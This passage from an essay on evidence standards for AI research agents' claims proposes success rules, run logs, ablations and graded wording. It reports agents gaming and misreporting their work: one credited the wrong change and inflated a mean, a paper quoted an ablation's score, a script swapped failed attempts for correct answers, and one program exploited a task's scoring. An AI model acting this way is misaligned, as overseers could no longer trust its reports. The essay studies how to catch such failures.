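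Claude Opus 5's Joint run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, raised the target's success rate from 17.7% to 50.3%. In the Data run on the same problems, the target succeeded on six more of 300 attempts, a gain of 2 points. In the Data run on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the target succeeded on five fewer of 267 attempts. The Harness runs raised the success rate by 16.7 points on the software problems and 12.0 points on the command-line tasks.

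Meng and colleagues warn against reading the Harness results as a share of the 32.7-point joint gain, because the Harness runs used a different target model, one already trained to follow instructions. Those results therefore don't show that the harness supplied half of the gain. The Data runs fixed the training settings, so they don't measure everything that training could contribute. Each result comes from a single run, and the agents saw the test tasks while they worked.

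Comparisons inside the Joint runs are more direct because they hold the harness and the tasks fixed. Meng and colleagues found ten comparisons between a trained model and the original, or between heavier and lighter training. The more heavily trained model did worse in eight, and in the other two it solved one more task. These tests were small, but they give little support to the general claim that training produced the gains.

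In one run, however, training clearly helped. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained its target on 227 worked examples of software tasks, after an earlier attempt had produced a model that wrote malformed tool calls. On 30 tasks with three attempts each, the new model succeeded 60.0% of the time and the untrained one 34.4%, both in the same harness. Removing the training would therefore lower the success rate by about 26 points. A full four-way comparison would also require the trained model's score in the original harness. That score could be low, since a model trained to use one set of tools may handle another badly.

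Even a null result needs the code checks described earlier. In another Data run, Opus 5 increased its training set from 45 examples to 1,691, but the target's score stayed between 3.4% and 5.6%, which made more data seem useless. Opus 5 then discovered that its data format merged the model's reasoning with its answers, which had taught the model to stop reasoning. After Opus 5 fixed the format and used 690 examples, the score in the agent's own tests rose to 10.1%. The error had hidden the effect of the format, but the run still produced no overall gain. In the official evaluation, the target scored 7.9%, below its starting score of 10.5%.

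### Whether agents choose the right ablations

An agent can run its ablations correctly and still omit the one that would show its novelty claim is overstated, as Fable 5.1's was in InnovationEval. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tested how well language models plan ablations. In one task, a model read a paper up to its method section and proposed up to five ablations, which automatic judges compared with those the researchers had run. In the other, it read a full submission and proposed up to two missing ablations, which the judges compared with those reviewers had requested.

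The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations on average, and about a third of its proposals matched one. Ten doctoral students each did the first task for one paper. They scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of ablations found with the share of proposals that match. The sample is small, and newer models may well match the students by now.

A proposal that matches nothing in the paper could still be good. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals by hand and found only seven valuable ones that the researchers had not run, so the scoring is probably not much too strict. However, the automatic judges agreed only moderately with people.

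Models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a replacement, which was often just a different value for a setting. An agent with this habit might test three sizes of gate and never train the classifier without one. For work that changes existing code, comparing the baseline's files with the final program's is a better guide to what to ablate than a model's suggestions, because it lists every change. A reader would notice the new schedule this way even if the report never mentioned it. The ablation should test each change that could affect the score, or hold it fixed.

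An agent can also commit to an explanation before it sees the result. In AHE, the method described in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the agent records which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break. In the next round, AHE compares these predictions with the results and either confirms or reverts each edit. The agent can't change the model, its reasoning budget or the scoring program, which rules out several other causes of a gain. The predictions are useful evidence, but they don't replace an ablation. A task can succeed or fail by chance, and if the agent predicts that two edits in the same round will fix the same task, a success doesn't show which edit caused it.

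### Why a change works, and where

The four-way comparison shows that the schedule raised accuracy, but not why. Agents tend to supply an explanation anyway. Eulig (2026) argues in *Position* that evaluators should judge the explanation separately from the result, because an agent can get the result right and the explanation wrong.

Eulig's evidence comes from 28 runs in a physics simulation, where coding agents had to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light reaches a detector in ice. In seven runs, the agent's result held up on its own data, but its explanation contradicted the data or extended to conditions that the data did not support. This happened in four of the 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of the eight runs with two Gemini 2.5 models.

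Three of the Opus agents made the same mistake. They measured the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration. At 10 metres, this share averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents attributed the difference to electrons producing a sharper initial flash. Eulig reanalysed the same events with a fixed window, the first nanosecond after the light begins to arrive, and got 17% for electrons and 37% for muons, which means that muons produce the sharper flash.

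The agents' measure reflected the amount of light. At 10 metres, electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so they are more likely to include a few very late ones. These late photons lengthen the event, so most of its light falls in the first quarter. At 25 metres, where the two particles produce similar amounts of light, the measure gave 51% for both. An ablation at 10 metres would have shown that the measure worked, but not that the explanation was false.

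An agent that was honest on one point could still be inaccurate on another. Another Opus agent correctly rejected a false statement that Eulig had planted in its instructions. It then defended the measure it had chosen by saying that muon light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds.

These runs show that such errors happen but not how often. They cover one simulation and older models, and Eulig alone classified them. Opus made three such errors in five runs without a more structured prompt and none in five runs with it, so the prompt seemed to help, but both Gemini models still made such errors with it.

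Eulig recommends testing an explanation by using it to predict a result, including the direction of the effect, under conditions that the agent did not use to support it. This check exposed four of the seven false explanations. Recomputing a measure already known to work exposed the other three, but such a measure doesn't always exist. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how well the checks would work on new cases.

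The same approach works for the classifier. Suppose the agent says the new schedule helps because its small steps late in training let the network settle. The advantage should then appear mainly after the steps become small. If the new schedule is already 0.9 points ahead halfway through, before the steps shrink, the explanation is wrong. If the advantage appears late, the explanation has passed one test, but other explanations could predict the same pattern.

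A team that will use the classifier on the same kind of images as in the test may not need an explanation of the gain. Eulig accepts that checking results alone is reasonable when the conditions of use match those of the test. An explanation matters more when a team wants to apply the change elsewhere, but even a good one doesn't replace testing the change there.

Gains from agents' edits do not always carry over to new settings. Wang and colleagues' four evolved MiniSWE systems all scored higher than the starting system on the coding tasks used to develop them, by 1.8 to 4.4 points, but all scored lower on a second coding benchmark, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. Zhou and colleagues found that one of their two successful observation edits also raised success rates on two physical robots, while two edits to a question-answering program did not help on real robots. A team with a larger network or a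 different dataset would need to train with both the old and new schedules in that setting before counting on the new schedule's 0.9-point gain.

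## An evidence standard for agents' claims about their own gains

The reader needed 40 extra runs to find out that the schedule, not the gate, had improved the classifier. The agent could have done those runs more easily because it already had the code, data and chips. Under a sensible standard, therefore, the agent supplies the evidence and the reader tests it. The record and grades proposed here combine the checks described so far. They are not an established standard, and nobody has tested them as a set.

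### What the agent should hand over

| Item | Failure it exposes | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for success, fixed before the results | Switching the metric, data or threshold after seeing the scores | A rule that was too lenient from the start |
| A log of every attempt, including baseline runs | Reporting the best of many attempts, or tuning only the new version | Runs launched outside the logging software |
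| Exact versions of the code, data and scoring program | A report that describes a different program from the one that ran | A bug in the recorded version |
| Results listed by run | Numbers from the wrong run, or one seed presented as a mean | A correctly copied number from faulty code |
| Confirmation on fresh seeds, for both versions | Luck, including the luck of the best attempt | Leaks and bugs that affect every run |
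| An ablation for each credited change | Credit given to the wrong change | A wrong explanation of why the change works |

For the classifier, the success rule might require the new program to beat an equally tuned plain one by at least 0.5 points, averaged over ten fresh seeds, on images that the search never used. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would also have to exclude zero. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), which tests a data-analysis agent, shows how strict such a rule can be. Before the test, the researchers fixed the metrics, the comparison and the verbs they could use to describe the outcome, and they recorded a hash of every frozen file. They then ran each system once on the 80 test tasks and did not test again if a difference remained unresolved. Because they had used the validation tasks many times during development, they report validation scores only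 beside the corresponding test scores.

An agent can write a good rule and then ignore it, as Fujimura's agent did in the first draft of its wetlands paper. The lapse was easy to find because the agent had to commit its plans to version control before running the experiments. It also had to label exploratory claims and supply one command that regenerates every number, table and figure without calling an AI model.

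Recording the code version can take almost no effort. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a contest to train a model for tables as fast as possible, the training script copies its own source code into the log, so one file holds both the result and the program that produced it. The copied code would not capture changes to the data or imported libraries, so those need their own hashes or version numbers.

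### Wording that matches the evidence

A report can then grade each claim by the evidence behind it.

| Grade | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None beyond the report | "The agent reports an accuracy of 72.1%." |
| Observed once | A number traced to a run of code that does what the report describes | "One run scored 72.1%, the best of 40 attempts." |
| Gain confirmed | Fresh seeds for both versions, a fair baseline, unused test data and a rule fixed in advance | "The final program is 1.0 points more accurate than the original." |
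| Cause isolated | All of the above, plus an ablation that separates this change from the others | "The new schedule adds 0.9 points." |

A fifth verdict, "contradicted", applies when there is good evidence against a claim. Each claim gets its own verdict, so one report may contain several. If the baseline was not tuned, the agent can call a gain confirmed only "over the baseline as published".

The contest for table models shows the difference between the top two grades. Its eighth record averaged 2.28 minutes over 31 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.52. The ninth averaged 0.93 minutes over another 31 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference is about 14 standard errors, too large to be plausibly explained by luck in the timings. But the ninth record combines settings found by an autoresearch loop with a change to the optimizer and a new decoder, so the timings confirm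 a gain but don't show how much any of the three contributed.

*Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar contest for models of linked databases. It calls its list of records "not controlled comparisons" and uses a separate set of matched runs with several seeds to work out what caused the gains.

*ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a team of agents that writes papers, offers a precedent for graded wording. One agent lists the claims the paper may make, with the evidence, scope and strength of each, and the writing agents may use no others. A comparison counts as "strong" only if a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05. Software also rejects wording that is too broad, such as "linear classifiers" when the experiments covered only one kind, unless the sentence makes the limit clear. The scope check is a useful addition to the grades above. The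 0.05 threshold protects less well, because the best of 40 useless attempts will often pass it.

### Existing proposals and whether anyone has tested them

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log that agents can add to but not edit. Every program, result file, draft and claim gets its own identifier. The log records where each item came from, which evaluator and version judged it, and the verdict. Each claim also links to the exact value that supports it.

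In one example, an agent writes that a method improves accuracy by 4.2 points, but the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. A checker compares the two values and marks the claim "unsupported". A reviewer can then list all such claims with one query instead of reading thousands of model calls. The log also keeps rejected candidates and failed replications. If the operator has to withhold private data, the entry stays in place without its contents, so the reader can tell hidden evidence from missing evidence.

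Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who built a working checker of their own, point out that Yin and colleagues did not implement this design. Yin and colleagues do describe the tests it would need, including one that would measure whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with the new log than with the best existing records. They also acknowledge that a log can accurately preserve a bad evaluator's verdicts.

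Chain of evidence, a standard that Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose in *ScientistOne*, has been tested more. It requires every claim to be traceable through recorded steps to a source. Numbers must trace back to logged outputs, descriptions of the method to the code, and conclusions to the results that support them. The researchers built an agent, also called ScientistOne, to meet the standard and compared it with four other systems running on the same language model. Each system wrote 15 papers on computer-systems problems, such as how to spread AI models across chips.

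| System | Reported score reproduced | Described method matches the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, second version | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

The result in the last column is partly unfair to The AI Scientist, whose design did not suit these tasks. Its wrong scores are more informative, because in four of its seven failures the score in the paper came from a different experiment than the submitted code. One paper reported 25.39, the score of an ablation, for a program that scored 22.79.

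ScientistOne also tags each number in a paper with a line in its experiment log, and 627 of 639 tagged numbers matched the log. But the check accepts any value within 5% of the logged one. For the classifier's true mean of 71.70%, that means anything from 68.1% to 75.3%, so both the inflated 72.1% and the baseline's 71.0% would pass. A tolerance for checking an improvement claim has to be much smaller than the claimed gain.

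Meng and colleagues designed the audit, built ScientistOne, the winning system, and ran the comparison. People confirmed the failed scores by hand, but Meng and colleagues did not measure how many faults the audit missed. It missed at least one in ScientistOne's work, where a program exploited a gap in a task's scoring by arranging the columns differently in different blocks of rows. Only one of five AI judges flagged the program, so the audit counted no violation. The audit also does not test whether a gain exceeds chance or is attributed to the right cause, and Meng and colleagues describe checking conclusions as an open problem.

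*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of 24 working systems, proposes a checklist for reviewers. For each disclosure, the checklist gives the failure that the disclosure addresses and the least evidence a reviewer should accept. The survey found seeds or traces for only nine of the 24 systems (38%). It also found nine systems that run a closed loop, in which results feed back into the next experiment. Only one of those had outside validation inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents. These counts show why a checklist might help, but they do not show whether reviewers who use one catch more errors.

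Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, already follow a narrower rule. People and AI systems compete to be the fastest to train a small language model to a loss (prediction error) of 3.28 on validation text. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a study of such contests, quotes the rule, which requires entrants to supply enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their mean loss is no higher than 3.28.

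If n runs have a mean loss of L and seed noise is s, the rule requires

(3.28 − L) × √n / s ≥ 2.33

*A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) gives the seed noise near the target as about 0.0013. At that noise level, a single run would have to score 3.2770 or lower, while the mean of four runs could be as high as 3.2785 and the mean of 16 as high as 3.2792. An entrant can use more runs to support a claim of a smaller margin, but a single run just under 3.28 isn't enough.

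The rule does not correct for the number of attempts. If an agent tried 40 faster programs whose true mean loss was exactly 3.28, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. The rule also tests the loss, not the time, and does not apply to changes that speed up the program without changing the model. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system whose entry seems to be of this kind. The system rewrote low-level chip code and cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, a gain of 1.6%. Two earlier AI systems had gained 0.9% and 1.3%.

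Differences in timing can easily be as large as a small speed gain. The contest's record 22 looks 1.9% slower than the original time for record 21 but 0.8% faster than a later timing of it. Claims of small speed gains therefore need repeated timings of both programs on the same machine.

The contest has more than 60 records, so the rule is clearly practical, though that does not show how many false records it lets through. The rule also does not establish which change caused a gain, because the organizers encourage entrants to combine other people's pending changes. Later entrants reuse some changes many times, including one from record 14 that reappears in seven later records. This reuse is encouraging, but it does not isolate a change's effect as an ablation would.

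### Who should check

The preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, reports the largest trial of agents checking agents. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories spent twelve weeks writing and reviewing 936 studies. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to output files. Agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. Linking numbers to files is therefore feasible at large scale, at least for studies small enough to rerun.

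The agents' reviews were much less reliable when the reviewers saw only the text. In a journal that one laboratory's agents founded, such reviewers caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these described the limitation. When the reviewers were unavailable, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, the script had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then checked its own submission and found leaked benchmark answers. Without them, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

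A guest editor also turned 276 reviewer criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases and minor ones in 24 of 120. The criticisms were often worth testing, but about half of even the major ones did not overturn the conclusion. These comparisons used different sets of papers, so they don't measure exactly how much running the code helps. They are consistent with Maier's conclusion that the agents were reliable at checking numbers against files and claims against code.

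The agents were worse at judging what results mean. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. Many agents also ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots.

Software should therefore check that the record is complete, and an agent from a different developer should rerun the code. *Beyond the Text* describes a tool that both reads the code and reruns it. A person should decide whether the conclusion follows, at least when much depends on it. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes a similar division, with automatic checks for everything, human review of random samples and flagged items, and full review for high-stakes claims.

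A person should also confirm any accusation before the checker publishes it. In November 2026, a widely shared post said that an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of the audit's roughly 50,000 papers got only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism and retractions, and that this screening found little. The 872 claimed errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

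Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, to examine some of them. The first concerned a paper that said its simulations matched observations of how galaxies' chemical make-up changes over time. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The audit's proposed correction was barely readable and relied on a single calibration that researchers in the field generally avoid. Durrett and Torrey looked at only a few cases, which they did not choose at random, so their examples can't be used to estimate an overall error rate. But each false accusation took up an expert's time, and the named researchers stood publicly accused of error in the meantime.

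AI audits can work well when an expert checks the results first. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to examine a few dozen mathematics papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. Errors are also easier to identify in a proof than in a judgment about how well simulations match observations.

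A checker that reports a gain as false should also document its evidence. It should name the run, the expected value and the value it found, and supply the script that shows the difference. If it only failed to trace a number, it should report that number as "unverified".

### Cost, gaming and double standards

Software can write the logs and hashes cheaply during the runs, though developers may object that the full record costs too much. Reviews can also be cheap. The agents' journal handled 1,408 of them for $52.65, or less than four cents each, although its text-only reviews were the unreliable kind.

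New training runs require more resources. The classifier's 40-run search could need another 80 runs, with 40 for the four-way comparison and 40 to give the baseline equal tuning. The grades let a developer decide how many extra runs to do, and an agent that claims only "observed once" needs none. The storage and privacy burdens are harder to estimate, and Mo accepts that detailed logs add to both.

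A more serious objection is that agents will learn to fill in the form without doing the work. A hash proves that a file hasn't changed, but the file may have been wrong from the start. Agents can also satisfy their own checks by accident, as Claude Fable 5 did with its faulty completeness check. The checker should therefore rely on logs that the launching software writes, and also rerun from scratch a few experiments chosen at random after the agent has finished.

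Bad checking can teach agents to hide problems. If reviewers object to a disclosed weakness as often as to a hidden one, an agent trained to please them does better by leaving the weakness out. Rewards can also encourage agents to report failures. In the 936-agent study, negative results were cited as often as positive ones once they earned the same credit, and only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. A standard should give an agent full credit for showing that its own idea failed.

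The third objection is that few human researchers supply a record like this. Mo answers that people can be questioned, and that they risk their reputations and careers if they mislead. An agent risks nothing, and its explanation may not match what it did. This argument is incomplete, because the people and companies that run agents do have reputations, and Mo wants a named human to be responsible for checking each AI contribution.

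Scale is a better reason to ask more of agents than of people. An agent can make a hundred attempts overnight, which makes selection a bigger problem, and its software can log them all automatically. Auditors also need those logs, since the auditor that Mo cites from Luo and colleagues' work could not reliably spot faults from the paper alone. The grades should be the same for people and agents. A person who reports the best of 40 runs has also observed that result only once, and people and AI systems already follow the same rule in the speedrun.

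### The record for the invented report

The agent originally claimed that "adding a gating module raises accuracy from 71.0% to 72.1% (mean of three seeds)". Suppose the reader fixed the success rule suggested above before starting the 40 new runs, and scored those runs on images the search had never used.

| Item | From the agent | After the reader's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rule | None | A gain of at least 0.5 points, with an interval that excludes zero |
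| Attempts | 40 in the logs, none mentioned in the report; one run of the plain model | The same tuning effort for all four combinations |
| Code | Gate and new schedule together; the report names only the gate | Four programs, one for each combination |
| Results by run | Gated: 72.12%, 71.58%, 71.40%; plain: 71.0% | Ten scores for each program |
| Fresh seeds | At most two gated runs, averaging 71.49%; none for the plain model | Original 71.0%, final program 72.0% |
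| Ablation | None | Gate 0.1 points (−0.3 to 0.5); schedule 0.9 points (0.5 to 1.3) |

The agent's evidence alone shows only that a program with a gate and a new schedule scored 72.1% in its best run, which qualifies as "observed once". The mean of three seeds was 71.70%, not 72.1% as the agent reported. The claim that the gate caused the gain is unsupported.

The reader's runs change the grades. They confirm the final program's gain of 1.0 points (95% interval 0.5 to 1.5). They isolate the schedule's contribution, although the reason it helps is still unknown. They contradict the claim that the gate adds 1.1 points, since the interval for its effect extends only to 0.5. A corrected summary would read: "The final program is 1.0 points more accurate than the original. The new learning-rate schedule accounts for about 0.9 points of this, and we found no measurable benefit from the gate."
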